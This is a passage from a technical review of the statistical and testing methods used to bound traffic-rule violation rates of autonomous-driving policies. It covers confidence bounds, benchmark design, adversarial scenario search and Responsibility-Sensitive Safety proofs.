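A correlation ρ of only 0.1 makes the bound seven times higher. Nobody can estimate ρ from a test with no violations, because every frame gave the same result.

*Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* (Garcia, Gregorich and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem in dentistry. The trials gave 10,249 treatments to 2,424 young children and found no related adverse events. A child who tolerates the varnish once will probably tolerate it again, so repeat treatments are not independent. The paper therefore gives three upper bounds on the event rate, depending on the correlation between outcomes in the same child: 0.035 per cent for a correlation of 0, 0.092 per cent for 0.5 and 0.148 per cent for 1.

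These figures are consistent with a starting count of 8,548, the number of treatments after which staff reached a parent. That is a sensible choice, because a lack of reports is not evidence of safety when nobody could have reported an event. A driving developer could likewise publish the bound for frames, the bound for encounters and one in between.

Encounters can be related too. If all 60 took place at six crossings, and the policy's failures depend entirely on the crossing's layout, there are only six independent trials and the bound is 39 per cent. Each trial should be the largest group of events that would tend to succeed or fail together.

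### Correcting for violations the checker misses

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking of any report of zero events how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for adverse events. The thoroughness of the search corresponds to the sensitivity of a driving checker.

If the checker catches a share s of real violations, the chance that it flags one on a given occasion is p × s. A clean record limits p × s to about 3/n, so

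upper bound on p ≈ 3 ÷ (n × s)

With 200 clean trials, the bound is 1.5 per cent for a perfect checker, 1.7 per cent if the checker's sensitivity, s, is 0.9, and 3 per cent if s is 0.5. With 20 clean trials and an s of 0.1, the bound is above 100 per cent, so the test rules out nothing.

The estimate of s is uncertain too. Suppose, as before, that the checker flags 97 of 100 planted violations. To have 95 per cent confidence in the final figure, the developer can allow a 2.5 per cent chance of error in each of two bounds, one on s and one on the flagged rate. The lower bound on s is then 0.915, and 200 clean trials give an upper bound of 1.83 per cent on the flagged rate. Dividing 1.83 per cent by 0.915 gives an upper bound of 2.0 per cent on the true violation rate. This again assumes that the planted violations are no easier to detect than the policy's real ones.

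### Rates per mile

Developers often count miles instead of occasions. If violations occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the number in M miles follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of none is e^(−λM). Setting this chance to 0.05 and solving for λ gives an upper bound of about 3/M, which is the rule of three with miles in place of trials.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to deaths. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. They treated each mile as a trial and calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to cover without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their rate was no higher:

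n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years.

This is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes much longer. The second row below gives the miles needed for an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating a 20 per cent improvement, if the cars really are that much better.

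| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than humans, with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Show a rate 20% lower than humans | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The number in the second row is so large because death counts vary by chance. Over 11.3 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the safer cars about 99. A count of around 99 typically varies by about 10 either way, so the difference of 25 is just large enough to distinguish from chance. Over a tenth of the distance, the expected counts would be about 12 and 10, a difference that chance could easily produce.

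*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes the RAND model, and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, for using a Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate for low crash counts. This doesn't affect the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from the exact formula. The Gaussian approximation is also good enough for the 11-billion-mile figure, because that involves about 99 expected deaths. The criticism matters more for a fleet that has had two or three fatal crashes.

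A more serious weakness is that the RAND model treats deaths as independent events, although one crash can kill several people. Counting fatal crashes instead would avoid this, but the benchmark would then have to be in fatal crashes too.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe through test driving alone before selling them. In 2015 Google had 55 test cars and had driven about 1.3 million autonomous miles since 2009. Waymo, its successor, has since reported more than 100 million driverless miles. A large commercial fleet could therefore reach 275 million miles, but only after its cars were carrying passengers. The formula also assumes that the software stays the same, but it changes as the miles accumulate.

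Miles are a poor unit for testing a rule about crossings. Suppose a car drives 3,000 miles, meets an occupied crossing every 10 miles and always yields. The upper bound on its violation rate is 1 per cent per occupied crossing, or 1 violation per 1,000 miles. If the developer moves the car to a district with an occupied crossing every mile, the bound per crossing still holds as long as the crossings are similar, but the bound per mile becomes ten times too low.

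### Starting from a prior belief

The calculations so far ignore everything the developer knew before the test. A Bayesian analysis includes that knowledge as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible violation rate. The analyst then updates the prior with the test results to get the probability that the true rate lies below a given figure. Most readers wrongly interpret the 95 per cent in a confidence bound as this probability.

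With a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, 20 clean trials give a bound of 13.3 per cent, close to the earlier 13.9 per cent. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice that gives more weight to very low and very high rates, gives a bound of just under 1 per cent after 200 clean trials, compared with 1.5 per cent from the rule of three. Neither prior describes what an engineer believes about a car, and the bound depends heavily on the choice of prior when a test finds few or no failures.

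*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that needs only one prior belief from the assessor. This could be a 90 per cent probability that the car's rate of fatal events is at least 100 times lower than the human rate. Many priors fit that belief. The method uses the least favourable one, which assumes that the car either just meets this goal or is just worse than the rate the developer wants to rule out.

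An assessor initially believes with probability θ that a car meets its goal of ε violations per mile, and wants to rule out a higher rate, p. The odds that the car meets its goal start at θ to 1 − θ. When both rates are very low, n miles without a violation multiply those odds by e^((p − ε) × n). The assessor needs odds of 19 to 1 to be 95 per cent confident that the car meets its goal.

- If θ is 0.9, the odds begin at 9 to 1 and have to grow by a factor of 2.1, which takes 69 million clean miles.
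- If θ is 0.1, they begin at 1 to 9 and have to grow by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that the same claim requires 275 million miles. By the same formula, an assessor who starts out 95 per cent sure of the claim has odds of 19 to 1 and needs no miles.

With this method, much of the argument therefore rests on the evidence for θ rather than on the test. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a strong belief could rest on a separate safety system, simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional means, that stops the car when something goes wrong. That is a reasonable basis if the system exists and covers the rule in question. Without such a system, a 90 per cent belief in a learned policy would have to come from simulation or the developer's opinion, and an outsider has little reason to accept the developer's opinion. Someone who doesn't share the prior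 can still use 3/n.

### How a zero comes to look stronger than it is

The formula 3/n applies to one policy and one rule, chosen before the test. Suppose a developer tests ten policies on 20 trials each, and all ten have a true violation rate of 5 per cent. Each has a 36 per cent chance of showing no violations, so the chance that at least one does is about 99 per cent. If the developer publishes only that policy's result, readers will calculate a bound of 13.9 per cent. A simple correction divides the permitted 5 per cent error by the number of policies, which gives a bound of 1 − 0.005^(1/20), or 23 per cent. Testing the chosen policy again on new scenes is better, because the ordinary formula then applies to the new trials.

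Choosing the critical rules after the test has the same effect. If a policy breaks each of 20 rules 5 per cent of the time, testing each rule 20 times will show zero violations for about seven of them.

A developer who counts from the first trial can stop at any point while the record is clean, and 1 − 0.05^(1/n) will still be a valid bound for the n trials completed. Restarting the count after a violation can make the bound invalid. If the true violation rate is 5 per cent, a developer who restarts each time will eventually get 59 clean trials in a row, which appears to show a rate below 5 per cent. On average this takes about 390 trials and includes about 20 violations. Restarting is legitimate after a real change to the policy, but the developer should then report the number of restarts, because some changes don't reduce the violation rate.

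Rounding can also hide violations. In *PlanRL*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in CARLA by reinforcement learning and reported collisions per kilometre to two decimal places. One entry for collisions with pedestrians is 0.00 ± 0.01 over three runs with different random seeds. As with the similar figure from Dagda and colleagues, a standard deviation above zero means that at least one run had a collision. One collision in a run of 80 km, with none in the other two runs, would give an average of 0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.007, which round to 0.00 ± 0.01.

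In two further tests in dense traffic, on 25 routes each, the same table lists 0.00 ± 0.00 pedestrian collisions per kilometre for the new policy. Lim and colleagues say they used three seeds to ensure statistical reliability. But the standard deviation measures only how much the runs differed, so it is zero whenever none of them has a collision. If the policy hit a pedestrian on 1 per cent of routes, all three runs of 25 routes would still have no pedestrian collisions about 47 per cent of the time.

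The paper doesn't state how far the cars drove. If the routes averaged 1 km, the three runs on each test covered 75 km, and the upper bound is 0.04 pedestrian collisions per kilometre, or one every 25 km. At that route length, rounding could not have hidden a collision, so the policy would have hit no pedestrians in these runs, but that is weak evidence of safety. The policy also ran red lights in both tests, 0.12 and 0.08 times per kilometre. The team evaluated each algorithm at the point in training where it performed best. If the team chose that point using the test routes, the results somewhat overstate the performance of all the algorithms.

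The misunderstanding is obvious when ± 0.00 follows a number other than zero. Huang and colleagues give one of their simulated policies a success rate of 0.20 ± 0.00. The policy completed 2 of 10 routes in each of three runs, or 6 of 30, which gives a 95 per cent interval of 8 to 39 per cent. They explain that the ± value reflects variation between test runs of a single trained policy. In Dagda and colleagues' paper, it reflects variation between three separately trained policies. That helps in judging whether the training method works reliably, but all three policies faced the same images, so it doesn't measure how they would do on others.

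The van team's simulated results include another zero. None of each policy's 30 episodes ended because of a stop-sign violation, while 12 to 16 per policy ended because the car ran a red light. The paper doesn't report how many stop signs were on the routes, so the policies may not have encountered any.

### Testing rare events faster

Kalra and Paddock list accelerated testing and simulation among the ways to reduce the number of test miles. The simplest form is to stage the encounters. A tester can send a pedestrian onto a crossing every two minutes instead of waiting for one to appear every 10 miles. This reduces the driving but not the number of trials, so a target of one failure in a million encounters still needs 3 million trials.

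Importance sampling reduces the trials as well. The tester makes dangerous scenes more common in simulation than on the road, then gives each failure a weight to correct for this:

weight = how often the scene occurs on the road ÷ how often it occurs in the test

Suppose a pedestrian steps out late from behind a van at 1 in 100,000 occupied crossings. The policy fails at 10 per cent of these crossings and never fails elsewhere, so its true failure rate is one in a million. The tester runs 2,000 simulated crossings and puts a late pedestrian in half of them. About 100 of those end in failure. Each failure is weighted by the real frequency of late pedestrians divided by their simulated frequency, which is 0.00001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.00002. The estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.00002 ÷ 2,000, or one in a million. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 million crossings to produce 100 failures.

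The advantage disappears if the policy doesn't fail in any of the 2,000 simulated crossings. The 1,000 crossings with late pedestrians then put an upper bound of 0.3 per cent on the failure rate in such scenes, which are so rare that they can add at most about 3 failures per 100 million crossings. The other 1,000 crossings give the same 0.3 per cent bound for ordinary scenes, which make up almost all real crossings. The overall bound is therefore about 0.3 per cent, which is worse than the 0.15 per cent from 2,000 ordinary trials without a failure.

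Importance sampling is a good way to measure the failures a tester finds, but a poor way to show that there are none, because in general it can't lower the bound from a clean test below about 3/n. The bound is about 3/n times the largest weight, and the largest weight is at least 1 because the weights average 1 over the test. A developer can claim the much lower figure only by showing separately that ordinary scenes produce almost no failures.

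Another method, multilevel splitting, divides a rare failure into more common steps. The tester needs a score for how close the car is to breaking the rule, such as the robustness score from temporal logic. Suppose 1 in 10 simulated approaches falls below a first level of the score, 1 in 10 of those falls below a second, and so on through six levels, the last of which is a violation. The failure rate is then 0.1^6, or one in a million. At each level, the tester restarts many simulations from the moments when earlier ones reached it. With 1,000 simulations per level, the estimate takes about 6,000 simulations.

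Splitting works only if the score falls gradually on the way to a violation. A car that brakes slightly too late will pass through every level, but one that doesn't detect the pedestrian at all may look safe until shortly before it fails. The tester would have stopped following that simulation long before then.

Importance sampling also requires the tester to know how often each dangerous scene occurs on real roads. If the tester assumes that late pedestrians appear at 1 in 100,000 crossings but the real figure is 1 in 10,000, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate. The test must also include every kind of scene in which the policy can fail, because a scene missing from the test adds nothing to the estimated failure rate, however common it is on the road.

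Finally, both methods measure failures in the simulator, so their estimates apply to the real car only if it fails as often as the simulated one. In the van study, the better policy completed 57 per cent of its simulated routes when it had the simulator's exact view of the scene and direct control of the car. After the team adapted it to a view reconstructed from a single camera and to controls a real van could use, it completed 27 per cent. A precise estimate of the original policy's failure rate would have been little help in predicting how the adapted version would drive.

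## Choosing tests in which the rule is hard to keep

An upper confidence bound gives every trial equal weight, but in most situations a car can keep a critical rule without special effort. A green light requires no response, and a car that is already braking for a red light only has to keep braking. A policy can pass a test made up of such situations without having learned the rule.

In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) show that a planner can score almost perfectly for obeying traffic lights in a popular test without seeing the lights. They removed the camera images from a planner called DrivoR, leaving it only the car's speed, its acceleration and a route command. They ran it on the second version of NAVSIM, which adds a second stage that starts from simulated moments near the recorded one. Without the images, the planner scored 100.0 per cent for obeying traffic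 lights in the first stage and 99.3 in the second. With them, it scored 99.8 and 98.3. Even a car that kept a constant speed scored 99.3 and 98.1.

The team also looked at scenes in which a planner without live images stopped for a red light or a crossing. In most of these scenes, the recorded car was already braking when the test began, so the planner only had to keep braking. A developer could therefore report near-perfect compliance with traffic lights for a car that can't detect them.

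In another experiment, the team replaced the live images with stored ones from earlier drives through the same place, which show the road layout but not the current traffic. On 14 recorded scenes in an open-loop test, this planner scored 87.1 and the one with live cameras scored 86.6. In 21 safety tests with artificial road users added, they scored 28.1 and 53.8 respectively. The samples are small, but a large difference between the planners appeared only in the safety tests.

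### Coverage

Suppose a policy fails at 10 per cent of crossings where a pedestrian steps out late, and never fails elsewhere. If 1 crossing in 100 is of that kind, a test of 300 randomly chosen crossings has a 74 per cent chance of showing no failures. A test of only 30 crossings, all with late pedestrians, has a 4 per cent chance of showing none. The second test is far better at revealing that the policy fails with late pedestrians, although the random test is still the right one for estimating how often the car fails on the road.

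Coverage is the share of the relevant kinds of situation that a test includes. To measure it, a tester lists the conditions that could make the rule harder to keep and divides each into levels. For a crossing, the list might have four timings for the pedestrian, three degrees of obstruction, three light levels, three approach speeds, and a dry or wet road. That makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 216 combinations. A test of 10,000 approaches on dry afternoons with a clear view would cover very few of these combinations.

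Testing all 216 combinations on a real track may be too expensive. Twelve well-chosen scenes are enough to include every pair of levels, such as a late pedestrian on a wet road. But they can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as a late pedestrian behind a van on a wet road. The tests can also reach full coverage while omitting a situation nobody thought to list, such as a driver waving a pedestrian across.

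Recorded driving covers hard situations poorly. *TerraZero* notes that most recorded miles consist of lane following, gentle curves and routine stops. Its simulator therefore takes only the road layout from recordings and adds randomly chosen jaywalkers, roadworks, crashed vehicles and other traffic, so one map can supply practically unlimited scenes.

### A test that rewards breaking the rule

A rule is especially hard to keep when breaking it would help the car reach its destination. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) is a closed-loop benchmark built around such cases. It places traffic signs on simulated sections of road taken from real maps of Moscow. The benchmark covers 34 signs, each with a program that checks for violations. It has 29 types of scenario because some signs share one.

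On some maps, two roads lead to the same destination and a sign forbids the shorter one. At junctions where the car must give way, a line of vehicles waits until the car approaches and then sets off across its path. At crosswalks, some pedestrians arrive late and others come in one group after another, so the car can't assume the way is clear once the first group has crossed.

Each type of scenario has 20 test maps, with 10 variants per map that differ in details such as starting speed and traffic density. This gives 5,800 test scenes. A run succeeds only if the car obeys the sign and reaches its destination.

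The team tested 17 planners. Eight were standard, and another eight were the same planners with built-in limits that force them to obey the sign, for example by braking hard before a stop line. The last was a fine-tuned version of PlanT-2, a standard planner. To fine-tune it, the team ran the eight constrained planners on separate training maps, selected good drives that reached their destination without a violation, and trained PlanT-2 to copy them, with each sign's identity as an extra input.

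| Scenario group | Types | Best standard planner | Fine-tuned PlanT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority (junctions, roundabouts, crosswalks) | 6 | 18.6% | 57.2% |
| Speed limits | 4 | 34.6% | 96.2% |
| Obstacles and reserved lanes | 8 | 3.7% | 90.8% |
| Forbidden and compulsory routes | 11 | 1.1% | 58.4% |

Averaged over all 29 types, the standard planners succeeded in 2.9 to 9.0 per cent of runs, the fine-tuned planner in 72.3 per cent and the best constrained planner in 80.0 per cent. CaRL reached its destination more often than any other standard planner, in 73.7 per cent of runs, but had the lowest joint score, 2.9 per cent.

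The standard planners' low scores show that a planner can be fairly good at reaching its destination and still break almost every rule that conflicts with its route. They don't show that the planners misread the signs, because the planners had no explicit access to the rules. The fine-tuned planner was tested on unfamiliar maps but familiar kinds of scene. The same programs selected its training drives and scored the test, so the earlier caution about using one checker for both applies.

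### Obeying the sign and arriving

The fine-tuned planner obeyed the sign in 96.6 per cent of the 5,800 runs and broke the rule in the other 198. In 1,430 of the runs where it obeyed the sign, it never arrived, which the compliance figure alone does not show.

One compulsory-direction sign, number 4.1.4 in the Russian code, is an extreme case. Compliance was 100 per cent over 200 test runs, but the car collided in 75 of them (37.5 per cent) and left the road in 28.5 per cent. It obeyed the sign and arrived in only 36.0 per cent. A developer who published only the violations, 0 in 200, could calculate an upper bound of 1.5 per cent on the violation rate. That bound might be too low, because a car that crashes before the junction cannot take the forbidden road. Smirnova and colleagues adopted the joint score partly for this reason.

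A joint score does not distinguish a policy that breaks the rule in 28 per cent of runs from one that gets stuck in 28 per cent. For a critical rule, the developer should therefore publish violations, failures to arrive and joint successes separately.

General driving scores can't replace these tests. Across the eight standard planners and the fine-tuned one, the rank correlation between the usual driving score and the joint score was −0.20. The collision rate correlated much more strongly with the joint score, at −0.93, but had almost no correlation with success on the routing signs. These figures are rough because they come from only nine planners, five of them variants of one simple model.

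### Hiding the sign from the policy

An input ablation removes one piece of information from a policy's input and repeats the test. Smirnova and colleagues removed the identity of every sign from the fine-tuned planner's input, so that it could detect an object but not which sign it was. Compliance over 580 runs fell from 90.3 to 28.9 per cent, and joint success fell from 72.8 to 15.4 per cent, which shows that the planner had learned to use the signs.

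How often a planner still complies after an ablation roughly measures how easy the test is. On the routing signs, the planner still complied in 50.9 per cent of runs without knowing which sign it faced, though it failed to arrive in more than half of those compliant runs. On NAVSIM, removing the cameras did not reduce DrivoR's traffic-light score, so the score is almost no evidence that the planner responds to traffic lights.

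A developer who claims that a policy never fails to yield could test it by leaving pedestrians in the simulated scene but deleting them from the policy's input. If the car still yields every time, it must be responding to something other than the pedestrians. For example, it may slow down at every crossing.

### Twenty crosswalk runs

Crosswalks were the one exception in the ablation by Smirnova and colleagues. The planner complied with sign 5.19, which marks a crosswalk, 100 per cent of the time both with and without sign identity. The researchers suggest that it relied on the road markings and visible pedestrians, which is plausible because both remained in its input.

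But the 100 per cent comes from only 20 runs, because the ablation used one variant of each test map and its 580 runs were spread evenly over 29 types. In the full test, which has 200 runs per type, crosswalk compliance was about 81 per cent, among the planner's worst results. The paper gives no sign number with the 81 per cent, but it treats crosswalks as a single class and names only one crosswalk sign, 5.19, so the two figures almost certainly refer to the same sign.

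The 20 clean runs alone would give an upper bound of 13.9 per cent on the violation rate, but the full test found a rate of about 19 per cent. If each run had a 19 per cent chance of a violation, 20 runs would all be clean only about 1.5 per cent of the time. This could be bad luck, but the subset also differs from the full test in other ways. At the full test's overall rate, the subset's 580 runs should include about 20 violations, but they included about 56. The paper doesn't explain why the subset was harder overall but easier at crosswalks.

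The fixed method for choosing variants may have left out the difficult crosswalk scenes, such as those with late pedestrians. The formula for the bound can't correct for that, because it assumes the trials are a fair sample of the conditions in the claim.

### Searching for violations by program

A tester can have a program look for hard scenes instead of choosing them by hand. The program runs a scene, measures how close the car came to breaking the rule, changes the scene, and keeps the changes that brought the car closer.

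Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation*, use a language model to set up such a search. Their tool, SLaFE, first asks GPT-4o-mini to describe the moment at which a driver breaks a given law, including who is present, where they are and what they are doing. A second round of questions turns that description into settings for a simulator. The program then changes the scenes to raise this score:

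score = drivable area inside the forbidden region ÷ all drivable area

When a pedestrian is on a crossing, the forbidden region is the crossing. Placing a vehicle in the next lane raises the score because it leaves less space where driving is lawful. Scenes that score well for one law are also tried on similar laws.

The team compared seven search tools on Apollo, an open-source driving system from Baidu, using ten Chinese and US traffic laws. Each tool had three hours of computing time. SLaFE found violations of all ten laws, VioHawk found violations of nine, and none of the other tools found violations of more than three. Only SLaFE and VioHawk found a violation of the law against driving over a crosswalk while a pedestrian is there. VioHawk found one in under five and a half minutes, and SLaFE found one about three and a half minutes after the previous violation it found.

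Language models can also help a search find different kinds of failure. In *AED*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained other cars in a simulator to provoke collisions that were the tested policy's fault. GPT-4o wrote a separate reward for each type of collision, and people watched videos to select the best version. Another model learned to filter out collisions of the wrong type. Against one learned policy on a motorway, an earlier search with a single hand-written reward caused collisions during left lane changes in 26 per cent of runs and during right lane changes in none. *AED* caused collisions during right lane changes in every run.

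The earlier search has a common weakness. Searches tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). Searching for each type of failure separately helps, but only for the types listed, and Qiu and colleagues used three.

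A search can also produce scenes that no driver could handle, such as a pedestrian who appears two metres in front of a moving car. The tester should therefore check that each scene can be driven lawfully. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) does this with a rule-based driver that reads the simulator's exact state. This driver completed 95 per cent of the paper's unfamiliar routes, so most of the learned policies' failures there were avoidable.

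Developers may find these tools hard to adopt. *From Research to Practice* (2026) reports that practitioners found AutoFuzz, one of these tools, promising. But many of their test scenes come from recordings they can't freely change, and their software doesn't yet support searches on this scale.

### What a failed search shows

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three tasks: finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. A search for violations addresses the first or second task, and a random sample addresses the third.

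A random sample with no violations supports an upper bound on the violation rate because every occasion, including those on which the policy fails, had a known chance of selection. A search that finds no violations doesn't support such a bound because it uses a score to choose tests. If the score is misleading, running the search for longer may not help. On Apollo, five tools each searched for three hours without finding a crosswalk violation, although another tool found one within minutes.

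A successful search doesn't give a violation rate either. The 100 per cent from Qiu and colleagues is the share of runs in which trained adversaries caused a collision, and ordinary drivers aren't trying to cause one. When the team used three adversaries instead of two, the figure for the same kind of policy fell to 12 per cent. A third adversary is unlikely to have made the policy safer, so the search probably worked less well.

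One confirmed violation disproves a claim that the policy never breaks the rule. A search that finds no violation can count as evidence for the claim if the tester shows that the search can find violations. One way to show this is to plant faults in copies of the policy, such as making one copy ignore pedestrians who come from the left, and run the search on each copy. If the search finds nine out of ten planted faults within an hour, a ten-hour search of the real policy that finds nothing is evidence against faults in it, mainly faults like the planted ones.

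### New places, objects and laws

If a policy trained on the test scenes, or on very similar ones, it may have memorised what to do in them without learning the rule. Testers usually guard against this by keeping some maps out of training. When Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data and tested it only there, its score rose slightly, from 39.0 to 42.7. Holding out two of CARLA's towns also didn't hurt performance, so memorised locations probably don't explain this planner's results.

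Unfamiliar objects and events caused more failures than new streets did. Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven policies on 100 pairs of routes in CARLA. The routes in each pair had the same location and traffic, but one contained something the policies had not met in training. Success rates on those routes were on average 22.8 per cent lower, relative to the familiar routes. In one scenario, a group of pedestrians walked along the road ahead of the car. SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that had handled the familiar version almost perfectly, hit them in 87 per cent of runs. Testing these policies only on new streets would have missed the larger problem.

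A rise in violations needs the same scrutiny as a count of zero. When the team covered stop signs with snow or stickers, SimLingo's stop-sign violations rose from 6 to 33 per cent of scenarios. SimLingo still stopped for the signs, but further back from the line, and CARLA counted that as a violation. The other three policies the team examined closely were unaffected.

Weather affects both what a car can see and how well it can stop. From 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in about 12 metres, and one that brakes at only 4 m/s² on a wet road needs about 24. If a tester adds rain to the camera images but leaves the road grip unchanged, the test covers only the effect on visibility. A car that starts braking 15 metres before a crossing would pass this test but would not stop in time on a wet road.

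The rule itself can change in a new jurisdiction. Smirnova and colleagues checked their 34 Russian signs against six other countries and found equivalents for between 84 per cent (France) and 100 per cent (Turkey) of them. Because the comparison starts from Russian signs, it can't reveal a rule that exists only elsewhere. *TerraZero* reports policies that work in new cities without further training and drive on the left where local traffic does. A policy can work out the side of the road from the lane directions on a map, but the map's geometry doesn't show whether the law allows a right turn on red. A result of zero violations of that rule therefore applies only where the law is the same.

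### The gap between simulation and the road

Hard scenes are dangerous to stage with real people, so most of these tests take place in simulation. Gerstenecker and colleagues say that doing well in the CARLA simulator is a necessary first step toward doing well on the road, but not sufficient. They are clearly right that it is not sufficient. Calling it necessary is reasonable for policies trained in CARLA, but a policy trained on real camera images might fail there just because the graphics differ from its training images.

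Simulators leave out different things. In *TrafficSignBench*, the planner receives each sign as data, so a faded sign or one behind a branch never causes an error. *TerraZero* has no images at all and represents the world as positions, speeds and shapes, which makes it fast. A result of zero violations in either would apply only to a car whose perception never fails.

Simulated pedestrians also behave more simply than real ones. Those in *TrafficSignBench* follow preset timings, whereas a real pedestrian may wait to see whether the car slows, step back, or start crossing because the car hesitated. A policy could therefore yield perfectly to the simulated pedestrians and still misjudge one who reacts to the car.

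A developer can measure part of the gap between simulation and reality by staging some of the simulated scenes on a closed track with a dummy pedestrian. If the simulated car starts braking 30 metres before the crossing and the real car, at the same speed, starts 22 metres before it, any simulated stop with less than 8 metres to spare might have been a failure on the track. If the simulated and real cars behave alike across many scenes, finding no violations in simulation is better evidence, at least for scenes like those staged.

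### Over-caution

Making tests harder can push developers towards a policy that slows down everywhere, and a scene that any slow car can pass doesn't test whether the policy noticed the other vehicle. Löwens and colleagues found that their planner without live images drove more slowly than the original, especially in places where traffic is often dense. Driving slowly reduces the number of encounters in a four-second test, so the planner avoided at-fault collisions in 98.3 per cent of scenes on the first version of NAVSIM, against 99.0 per cent with cameras. On Bench2Drive, it failed most routes but completed all five in which another vehicle merges from a slip road, because it had learned to always slow down before the merge.

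The opposite kind of scene contains something that needs no response, such as people standing on the pavement or roadworks in another lane. Two of the policies that Gerstenecker and colleagues tested drove about 10 per cent more slowly in such scenes. One of them, PlanT 2.0, swerved around a mailbox that was not in its path and risked hitting other vehicles. A count of failures to yield would not include the slowing or the swerve.

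Paired tests can distinguish a model that understands instructions from one that is only cautious. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) starts a car twice in the same scene with conflicting instructions, such as "turn left" and "go straight", and counts the pair as a success only if the car carries out both. In 60 runs through reconstructed real scenes, a model called Alpamayo 1.5 never crashed or left the road, but it completed none of the 30 pairs. In the paper's CARLA tests, for 93.2 per cent of successful runs, the run with the other instruction failed. The models mostly did what they would have done without the instruction, which sometimes matched it.

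The same design works for a traffic rule if the tester changes the scene instead of the instruction. Suppose a tester runs 25 crossings twice, once with a pedestrian on the crossing and once without, and keeps everything else the same. Three policies might give these results:

| Policy | Yields when occupied | Drives on when empty | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at every crossing | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
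| Never stops | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Responds to the pedestrian | 25 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 24 of 25 |

The first and third policies both have zero violations, and only the runs with an empty crossing show the difference between them. Those runs need a clear view of the crossing and the kerb, because slowing down is the right response when a parked van could be hiding someone.

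## What a formal guarantee adds and what it assumes

However well a tester chooses the scenes, a clean result covers only those scenes and others like them. A formal guarantee covers every case that its assumptions allow, including cases nobody has run. It has this form:

for every starting state in S and every behaviour of other road users in W, the drive satisfies φ

A formal proof shows that the driving policy satisfies a property, such as "no collision" or a traffic rule written in temporal logic, for a given set of positions and speeds. The proof relies on a model of what other road users may do and a model of how the car responds to its controls.

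If a car yields at all of 3,000 randomly chosen occupied crossings, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate at such crossings is below 0.1 per cent. The tester doesn't have to know why a car might fail, because fog, worn brakes and software faults are about as common in the sample as on the road. But the bound stays above zero, however large the sample. A formal guarantee rules out violations altogether, though only within S and W. If W contains only pedestrians who move at up to 2 metres per second, the proof doesn't cover one who runs.

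How useful a guarantee is therefore depends on the choice of S and W. For example, any car is provably safe if S contains only parked cars and W contains no other road users.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at Mobileye and Intel introduced in 2017, is a set of driving rules designed to make formal safety proofs possible. As Hasuo explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), each rule applies to one traffic scenario and consists of a condition and a "proper response". The car can check the condition from current positions and speeds. The proper response is a way of driving that avoids a collision if the car starts it while the condition holds.

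In the simplest scenario, one car follows another in a single lane. The condition is that the gap exceeds

v × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v + a × ρ)² ÷ 2b − v₁² ÷ 2b₁

Here v is the following car's speed, ρ its longest response time, a its maximum acceleration during that time, and b the rate at which it then brakes. The car ahead has speed v₁ and maximum braking rate b₁. If the result is negative, any gap is enough. The proper response is to start braking at rate b within time ρ.

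Suppose both cars drive at 15 m/s (54 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and b₁ = 8 m/s².

- During the response time, the following car covers 7.5 + 0.25 = 7.75 metres and reaches 16 m/s.
- It then takes 16² ÷ 8 = 32 metres to stop, which makes 39.75 metres in all.
- The car ahead stops within 15² ÷ 16 = 14.06 metres.

Under these assumptions, the gap must therefore exceed about 25.7 metres. Maierhofer and colleagues assume much harder braking and a quicker response, so the formula they used for German motorways gives about 5 metres at this speed, which is safe under their assumptions.

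The formula does not specify how the following car drives during its response time or how the car ahead brakes, so the proof begins with the worst case, in which the following car accelerates fully and the car ahead brakes fully. A gap large enough for that case is large enough for any other. The gap shrinks while the following car is faster than the car ahead and grows while it is slower. Because the car ahead brakes harder, the following car can change from slower to faster during the manoeuvre, but not back again before it stops. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when the following car has stopped, and the condition keeps it above zero at both moments.

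It follows that a car never hits the vehicle ahead if, at every moment, it either satisfies the condition or is carrying out a proper response that it began while the condition held. Hasuo gives two reasons why it is hard to show that a real car does this. First, the car's controller combines numerical optimisation with machine learning, so it is hard to prove anything about its behaviour. Second, the argument needs a rule for every moment of every drive, and each new scenario requires its own rule and proof.

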